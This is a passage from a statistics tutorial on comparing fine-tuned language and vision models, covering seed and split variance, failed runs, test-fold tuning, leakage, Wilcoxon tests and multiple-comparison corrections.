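The 2019 paper that introduced BERT reported that fine-tuning the larger version was sometimes unstable on small data sets. In 2020, Jesse Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT hundreds of times on each of four tasks, changing only the seeds, and their best runs scored well above earlier published results for the same model. Eve and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Xavier Bouthillier and colleagues for the view that data order, starting weights and tuning all add noise to benchmarks, but data splitting adds the most.

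### Separating the seed from the split

In fold 5 of the running example, B scored 1.5 points lower than A. The fold may contain examples that suit A, or B may have had an unlucky seed. With one run per fold, the researcher can't separate the two effects. If the researcher repeats the fold with new seeds, any change in the difference between A and B must come from the seeds, and half the square of that change is an unbiased estimate of the variance they cause.

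With R seeds per fold, averaged within the fold, the variance of a fold difference is

v = V_test + V_train + V_seed/R.

V_test comes from which examples land in the test fold, and V_train comes from how B's average advantage changes with the training sample. V_seed covers everything that changes when only the seeds change, including which test examples each trained model gets wrong.

Take invented values of 1.44, 0.25 and 1.00 for the three parts, in squared percentage points, and a between-fold covariance γ of 0.20. Fresh seeds add nothing to γ, so for ten folds the formulas give:

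| Seeds per fold | Fine-tuning runs | Variance of a fold difference | True standard error | Typical standard error in the uncorrected test | False-positive rate at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.69 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 13% |
| 3 | 60 | 2.02 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 15% |
| 5 | 100 | 1.89 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 16% |
| Unlimited | – | 1.69 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 17% |

Using three seeds triples the compute but reduces the true standard error by only 8%. It also makes the uncorrected test slightly worse, because reducing seed noise raises the correlation between the fold differences, here from 0.07 to 0.10.

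Extra seeds help more when results vary widely between seeds. If the seeds contributed a standard deviation of 3 points, about what the Bengali study measured for SahajBERT, three seeds per fold would lower the true standard error from 1.12 to 0.81 points. The researcher has to average the three results within each fold before testing, because entering all 30 differences separately would count every fold three times.

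### Runs that fail

Some fine-tuning runs learn almost nothing and give nearly every example the same label. Eve and colleagues saw this often with ViT-B/16, an image model they trained to find cancer in tissue scans. With 400 training images, about half of its runs stayed below 60% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 50%.

*BanglishDepYT* includes a similar case with a BiLSTM, an older type of network for text. With one of three seeds, it always predicted the same class and had an F1 of 33%. The other two seeds averaged about 80% on unprocessed text. The reported mean of 64.5%, with a standard deviation of 27 points, therefore doesn't represent either kind of run.

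Failed runs can reverse a comparison between two models. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews. They set aside 600,000 of their 650,000 labelled reviews to measure each trained model's accuracy almost exactly. They drew 50 small data sets from the remaining 50,000 reviews and ran 20 random splits on each. In the larger version of the experiment, each split had 3,000 reviews for training and validation and 750 for testing.

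Averaged over all 1,000 trained models of each type, BERT was 0.56 points more accurate on the 600,000 reviews. That lead is only just significant across the 50 repetitions (p = 0.037), so the "correct" ranking is slightly uncertain. BERT came first in only 24% of the repetitions with a single split, 30% with the average of 5 splits, and 56% with the average of 20.

XLM-RoBERTa won most individual splits, but a few of its runs failed badly enough to pull its mean below BERT's. Larger test sets did not help. Comparing the models on a single split with extra test data gave the correct ranking at most 18% of the time, because the extra data only made the measurement of XLM-RoBERTa's win on that split more precise.

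The improvement from 1 to 20 splits is convincing, since only the 20-split average was right in 21 repetitions and only the single split was right in 5 (p = 0.0025). But being right in 56% of 50 repetitions is not significantly different from chance. With 1,000 training examples, where BERT led by 2.9 points, a single split was right 68% of the time and the 20-split average was right 78% of the time, which is not a significant improvement.

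### What a failure does to the t-test

Suppose B beats A by about 1 point in 95% of runs and fails in the other 5%, losing by 30 points. On average, B then scores 0.55 points below A (0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55). The chance of at least one failure is 5% with one split, 23% with five, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty.

In the 60% of ten-fold experiments without a failure, B leads by about a point. If its lead varies between folds with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, it will usually be significant under both the uncorrected and the corrected t-test, and the scores will show no sign of the failures that make B worse.

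With one failure in ten folds, the mean difference is about −2.1 points, but the standard deviation rises to 9.8 and t is only −0.7. A more extreme failure would not move t much beyond −1, because it raises the standard deviation about as fast as it moves the mean. The t-test therefore either misses the failures or cannot confirm their effect. Fold differences with rare, extreme values are far from normal, and correcting for correlation does not change that.

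A paper should therefore report the number of failed runs next to the mean. Whether to choose by the mean depends on how people will use the procedure. Someone who checks validation accuracy after each run can restart a failed one, and may be better off with B. The restart rule is then part of the training procedure, so the comparison has to apply it to both A and B and use only training data to trigger it. Deleting failed runs after looking at their test scores would favour the less reliable procedure.

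### What additional splits improve

Eve and colleagues measure the benefit of extra splits with the *sample gain*. For each trained model, they take the gap between its score on the small test set and its nearly exact accuracy on the large held-out set, then average the gaps over K splits. The sample gain is how many times larger a single test set would have to be for its gap to vary as little as that average.

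On the Yelp data with 1,000 training examples, 20 splits gave a sample gain of 7.4 for BERT, 11.1 for XLM-RoBERTa and 6.1 for Qwen3-0.6B, a small generative model adapted for classification. Each test set had 250 reviews, so for BERT the 20 splits were equivalent to a single test set of about 1,850 reviews. This can exceed the 1,250 reviews in the whole data set because the 20 trained models make partly different mistakes, which average out.

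The gain is approximately

K / [1 + (K − 1)ω],

where ω is the correlation between two trained models' errors on the examples both were tested on, multiplied by the test set's share of the data. At ω = 0.1, 20 splits give a gain of 6.9, and no number of splits can give more than 10. Researchers can estimate ω after three splits and stop early if it is high.

The uncorrected t-test divides the variance by K, which assumes that 20 splits give a gain of 20. The measured gain for BERT's score is only 7.4, so the variance is about 2.7 times what the test assumes. Even 2.7 is too low, because the sample gain is calculated after subtracting each trained model's true accuracy, which removes any advantage that all 20 models owe to the same unusual data set. Adding splits therefore makes the uncorrected test less valid, even though it makes the estimate more precise.

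The corrected test has the opposite problem, in that it can miss consistent differences. In the tissue-scan experiments with 400 training images, the weakest of three networks ranked below both others in all 50 repetitions of 20 splits, but the corrected t-test found each difference significant in only 10% of repetitions. With 640 images, it found them significant in 32% and 26% of repetitions. Eve and colleagues also compared each network with itself, and the test gave false positives less than 3% of the time on average. The correction's extra term does not shrink with more splits, so adding splits soon stops increasing the test's power. A non-significant result from a small data set is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is wrong.

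### Ten seeds on one test set

Many papers keep one train/test split and change only the seed between runs, which takes as many fine-tuning runs as using new splits but gives less information. Eve and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations with 100 training examples and 20 runs each. For a small neural network, repeating one split gave a sample gain of 2.1, while new splits gave 6.7. For ridge regression, which makes no random choices, repeating the split gave no benefit.

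A t-test over seeds can still look very convincing. The Bengali team tested whether continuing SahajBERT's pretraining on the study's unlabelled comments improved the detection of depressive comments. The adapted model had a higher F1 for eight of the ten seeds, with a mean of 81.6% against 78.1%, and a paired t-test over seeds gave p = 0.0013.

All ten seeds used the same 150 test comments. For the seed with the largest F1 gap, the team also compared the two models' individual predictions. The adapted model corrected 17 of the original's errors and got 9 comments wrong that the original had right, and McNemar's test gave p = 0.170. The other nine seeds had smaller gaps, so they would probably have given even weaker evidence of a difference.

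The t-test over seeds implies a standard error of about 0.8 points for the mean difference in F1, while the 26 disagreements imply one of 3.4 points for the difference in accuracy. The second is larger because it includes the variation from drawing different test comments. As with repeated cross-validation, enough extra seeds would make a small accidental lead significant.

*BanglishDepYT* presents the seed test only as evidence that the gain is robust to training randomness, and calls for a larger test set or cross-validation to test whether it holds on new data. McNemar's test on one seed is also limited, because it ignores the other nine runs. The team could average each comment's result over all ten seeds and then compute the standard error across the 150 comments. This would remove much of the seed noise while still treating comments as the independent units. The result would apply only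 to models trained on these 700 comments, because the training sample never changed.

### Tuning on the test fold

Fine-tuning involves many choices, such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the checkpoint to keep. If the researcher bases these choices on test-fold scores, the reported score partly reflects the winning setting's luck on that fold.

Suppose B has ten candidate settings, all exactly as good as A, and any two disagree as often as A and B do in the running example. The difference between two settings' scores on a fold of 200 examples then has a standard deviation of 1.38 points, which corresponds to independent noise of about 0.98 points in each score. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. A researcher who picks the highest-scoring setting on each fold therefore gives B a spurious lead of about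 1.5 points.

This lead will be significant in the t-test because it appears on most folds. Correcting for overlapping data lowers the typical t in this example from about 4.2 to about 2.9, which is still significant. The correction widens the interval around the mean difference but does not remove the bias in the mean. If the researcher picks one setting for all ten folds by its average score, the bias drops to about 0.5 points. Tuning both procedures on the test folds removes the bias only if both benefit equally, and the one with more settings or more erratic runs will usually benefit more.

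An inner validation split prevents the problem. For each test fold in the running example:

1. Take the 1,800 examples in the other nine folds and set 200 of them aside for validation.
2. Train every setting on the remaining 1,600 and keep the one that scores best on the 200.
3. Retrain with that setting on all 1,800 examples, if the procedure calls for it.
4. Score the result once on the test fold.

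Different folds may end up with different settings, which is fine because tuning is part of the procedure. In a simulation by Eve and colleagues, a random search over settings for a small neural network produced 51 fits out of 20,000 with more than ten times the usual error, and anyone using that search would run the same risk.

With 200 validation examples, the choice of setting is noisy. Nested cross-validation replaces the single inner split with a full inner cross-validation. For ten outer folds, five inner folds and 12 settings, the formula in *Model validation in machine learning* gives 10 × (5 × 12 + 1) = 610 fine-tuning runs per procedure, compared with 130 for a single inner split with retraining. Few teams have the compute for this many runs, so it is often better to fix a short list of settings in advance.

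### Related examples in different folds

Information can also leak into the test fold through related examples, such as several complaints from one customer. Suppose 30% of test examples have a related example in the training set, and this raises B's accuracy on them by five points more than A's. Overall, B then gains 1.5 points relative to A that would disappear with new customers.

Repeating cross-validation makes a wrong result look more reliable. *Model validation in machine learning* points out that repeated splits can agree closely because the same data leak affects all of them. Before grouping related examples into the same fold, the researcher has to decide what will be new when people use the model, such as a customer, a patient or a hospital.

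Unlabelled text can leak too. The comments that the Bengali team used for further pretraining included the text of all 150 test comments, but not their labels. Only the adapted model saw that text, so any benefit from it adds to the measured difference. The team acknowledges this and says it would have to repeat the pretraining without the labelled comments to rule the effect out. The same leak occurs in cross-validation when a team adapts a model once on all the text and then splits the labelled part into folds.

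In *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) avoided tuning on test folds and splitting related examples across folds. They trained a tool to detect programming faults in language models from measurements taken during fine-tuning, so each example describes a fine-tuning experiment. Experiments with the same model and task resemble one another, so the team kept each such group in one of five outer folds. They averaged the measurements from repeated seeds into a single example, and fitted all preprocessing and tuned all settings inside the inner training folds.

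The 3,196 examples from one family of models came from only 20 combinations of model and task, or four per fold. The spread between folds would mostly reflect which combinations each fold happened to contain, so Jahan and colleagues report results for each combination instead of a standard deviation across folds.

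## Rank tests and comparisons of several models

A failed fine-tuning run can make the fold differences far from normal. Many researchers therefore replace the paired t-test with the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, which does not assume a normal distribution. But it still assumes that the differences are independent, so, like the t-test, it gives too many false positives on cross-validation folds.

### The Wilcoxon test on ten folds

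The test uses the sign of each fold difference and its place in the order of size:

1. Sort the k fold differences by absolute size. The smallest gets rank 1 and the largest rank k, and ties share their average rank.
2. Add up the ranks of the folds where B scored higher (R₊) and of those where A scored higher (R₋).
3. Take the smaller sum, T. If neither procedure is better and the differences are independent and symmetric around zero, each fold is equally likely to favour A or B. All 2ᵏ patterns of signs are then equally likely.
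4. The two-sided p-value is the share of those patterns in which the smaller sum is no larger than T.

In the running example, A won two folds, by 0.5 and 1.5 points. These differences have ranks 1.5 and 6, so R₋ is 7.5 and R₊ is 47.5. The smaller of the two rank sums is 7.5 or less in 42 of the 1,024 possible sign patterns, so p = 0.041, compared with 0.03 from the uncorrected t-test.

Researchers usually justify the Wilcoxon test by arguing that normality can't be checked with only five or ten differences. *Decoding Phone Pairs from MEG Signals Across Speech Modalities* (2025), a study that identifies speech sounds from brain recordings, gives this reason for using it. The test also limits the influence of an extreme fold. If a fold has the largest difference, it gets the same rank whether the loss is 3 points or 30.

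That protection can be a disadvantage when the extreme result is real, as when B usually wins by about a point but is worse on average because 5% of its runs fail. If B fails on one of 20 folds and wins the rest, R₋ is 20 and R₊ is 190, so B is rated significantly better, with p = 0.0007. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, warns that the test is miscalibrated when the differences are not symmetric, and rare failures make them very asymmetric.

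### Ranks do not remove the dependence

Between-fold covariance acts like a random shift common to all the fold differences. If the shift favours B, it turns some small losses into wins and moves B's existing wins up the ranking. R₊ therefore varies more than it would with independent folds.

For k independent differences, the variance of R₊ is k(k+1)(2k+1)/24, or 96.25 for ten folds. If the differences are normal with a correlation of 0.1, the variance rises to about 164, and the Wilcoxon test at the 5% level has a false-positive rate of slightly under 15%, almost the same as the t-test's.

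The correction in the corrected t-test cannot be applied directly to the Wilcoxon test, because it multiplies a variance estimated from the fold differences, while the Wilcoxon test's variance depends only on k.

### The smallest possible p-value

The strongest result the Wilcoxon test can produce is one procedure winning every fold. Only two of the 2ᵏ sign patterns are this extreme, one for each procedure, so the smallest two-sided p-value is

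2/2ᵏ.

The smallest two-sided p-value that an exact Wilcoxon signed-rank test can produce is 0.0625 for five folds, 0.031 for six and about 0.002 for ten. With five folds, therefore, no difference can be significant at the 5% level, however large it is. A one-sided test could reach 0.031, but only if the researcher chose the direction in advance.

Even these minimum p-values are too small when folds are correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, one of two equally good procedures wins all five folds about 11% of the time instead of 6.25%, and all ten folds about 1.3% of the time instead of 0.2%.

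The study of speech sounds used five fixed folds and a significance threshold of 0.01. If each test had compared only five pairs of scores, one per fold, no result could have met that threshold. Readers of such a study need to know how many pairs each test used.

*Long Live Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 study of Reddit responses to misinformation, classified 900 comments with nine models, using the same five folds throughout, and made 17 comparisons between models or sets of label descriptions. In nine of these, one side won every fold, which gave the lowest possible p-value, 0.0625. After adjustment for the number of comparisons, all 17 p-values were 1.000. The team notes that no comparison could have reached 0.05 with this design.

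The same team also ran a permutation test on the 900 individual predictions, and seven of the 17 comparisons were significant after adjustment. Four of the seven involved only models that were not trained on the comments. For those models the folds are just five test sets, so the fold-level Wilcoxon test was valid but discarded most of the information.

The other three compared fine-tuned RoBERTa with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given only instructions. Overall, RoBERTa's macro-F1 was 0.123 higher, and the adjusted p-value was 0.002. That p-value doesn't account for variation between RoBERTa's training runs, which may be large. RoBERTa's score had a standard deviation of 0.07 across folds, roughly twice what sampling 180 comments would produce for one fixed model. If the two models' fold scores were uncorrelated, the corrected t-test would give a p-value of about 0.07. RoBERTa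 is probably better here, but the evidence is weaker than 0.002 suggests.

### Folds of one data set and separate data sets

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) did much to popularize the Wilcoxon test in machine learning. Demšar recommended it for comparing two procedures across several data sets, with one score difference from each. The scores can come from cross-validation, but the test uses the spread between data sets, which usually have no examples in common, and not the spread between folds. The result bears on Dietterich's Question 9, which asks whether B tends to do better on other tasks.

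Demšar's worked example compares two versions of the decision-tree method C4.5 on 14 data sets. One version fixes the minimum number of training examples in a leaf at zero, and the other tunes it. The rank sums are 93 for the tuned version and 12 for the untuned one. With 14 pairs, the difference is significant at the 5% level if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so the tuned version is significantly better.

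Demšar gave three reasons for preferring ranks to a t-test here:

- A gain of one point may mean something different on an easy task than on a hard one.
- There are rarely enough data sets to rely on normality.
- One unusual data set can dominate the mean.

In Demšar's experiments with 1,000 selections of ten data sets from a collection of 40, the Wilcoxon test nearly always gave lower p-values than the t-test. Demšar did not measure false-positive rates, which weakens this result as support for the Wilcoxon test. The paper's table for the sign test, which only counts wins, lists five wins out of five as significant at the 5% level, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.0625, the same as in the Wilcoxon test.

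Some later work blurs the distinction between folds and data sets. Oh (2026), in *Position*, writes that Demšar showed that t-tests over cross-validation folds inflate false positives, "leading to a preference for non-parametric alternatives". But Demšar credits Dietterich with that finding and reports no such experiment, and Demšar's preference for rank tests was about separate data sets. Oh's sentence could easily mislead readers into thinking that switching to the Wilcoxon test solves the problem with folds.

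Demšar advised against pooling individual fold scores from all the data sets in one analysis, because the available methods require independent observations and the training sets overlap. Ten folds on each of eight data sets should therefore give eight differences, one per data set, rather than 80.

Separate data sets are not always independent either. Two collections of tweets may come from the same users, and several benchmarks may reuse the same source texts. If a team picks data sets because they suit its method, they are also a poor sample of future tasks.

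An average over data sets can also hide how uneven a model's lead is. Oh examined comparisons between leading models on ten public benchmarks. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one of three checks: its lead had to be more than negligible relative to how much the gap varied between tasks, it had to win on more than 60% of tasks, and its lead could not depend on a fifth or fewer of the tasks.

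### Many pairs, many chances

Comparing K models with one another takes K(K−1)/2 tests, so four models need six. If the models are equally good and the six tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%.

Tests between pairs of models are not independent, because each model appears in several pairs. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and found at least one false positive in 19% of 2,000 repetitions. This rate is lower than it would be if the tests were independent, because false positives tend to occur together. A model that does unusually well by chance may beat two or three others at once.

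This simulation used tests that are valid for a single pair. The uncorrected fold t-test might have a false-positive rate of 15% per comparison, and six independent tests at that rate would produce at least one false positive 62% of the time.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For six tests, each p-value must be below 0.0083. In the simulation, the correction reduced the chance of any false positive to 4%. Mandujano Reyes also compared six real language models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three after it.

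To compare several models on several data sets, Demšar recommends starting with the *Friedman test*. It ranks the models on each data set and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, the researcher can test individual pairs of models.

Choosing the comparisons in advance can determine whether any difference is significant. Demšar's example compares four versions of C4.5 on the same 14 data sets, with average ranks of 1.96, 2.00, 2.89 and 3.14. The Friedman test shows a difference somewhere among them. In a test of all six pairs, average ranks must differ by 1.25 to be significant, and the largest gap is 1.18. But if the plan from the start is to test only whether each tuned version improves on the untuned one, there are three comparisons, and two are significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons.

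### Holm's and Benjamini and Hochberg's procedures

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, introduced a method that never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni and gives the same protection. For m tests at the 5% level:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m. If it is larger, stop: nothing is significant.
3. Otherwise, call it significant and compare the next with 0.05/(m−1), then the next with 0.05/(m−2), and so on.
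4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That one and all larger ones are not significant.

This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. Before the procedure first rejects a true one, it can have rejected at most the m − m₀ false ones, so its threshold is then at most 0.05/m₀. If the p-values are valid, the chance that any of the m₀ true hypotheses has one that low is at most m₀ × 0.05/m₀ = 0.05, whether or not the tests are independent.

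Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less strict goal. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Their procedure keeps it at 5% if the tests are independent, and under some kinds of positive dependence:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with 0.05 × i/m.
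3. Find the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold.
4. Call that one and all smaller ones significant.

Suppose the researcher in the running example adds two more training procedures, C and D, and runs the uncorrected fold t-test on all six pairs. The p-value for A and B is 0.032 with one more digit, and the other five are invented. The last column shows what the corrected t-test would give.

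| Pair | Uncorrected p | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0.002 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.016 |
| A and C | 0.008 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | 0.044 |
| B and D | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.11 |
| A and B | 0.032 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 | 0.11 |
| B and C | 0.20 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 | 0.37 |
| C and D | 0.60 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.72 |

With the uncorrected p-values, Holm's procedure gives two significant results and stops at 0.030. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure gives four. The p-value of 0.030 for B and D is above its own threshold, but the result counts as significant because the next larger p-value, 0.032, is below its threshold.

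With the corrected p-values, no difference is significant under either procedure. The smallest is 0.016, which is above Holm's first threshold of 0.0083. Every corrected p-value is also above the Benjamini and Hochberg threshold in its row.

Adjusting for the number of tests cannot replace the correction for dependent folds, because the adjustment assumes that each p-value is valid. For six tests, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0083. If the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value should fall below that threshold only 0.83% of the time. With ten folds and a correlation of 0.1, the uncorrected t-test gives a p-value that low about 4.6% of the time, which is nearly the 5% false-positive rate of a single valid test with no adjustment.
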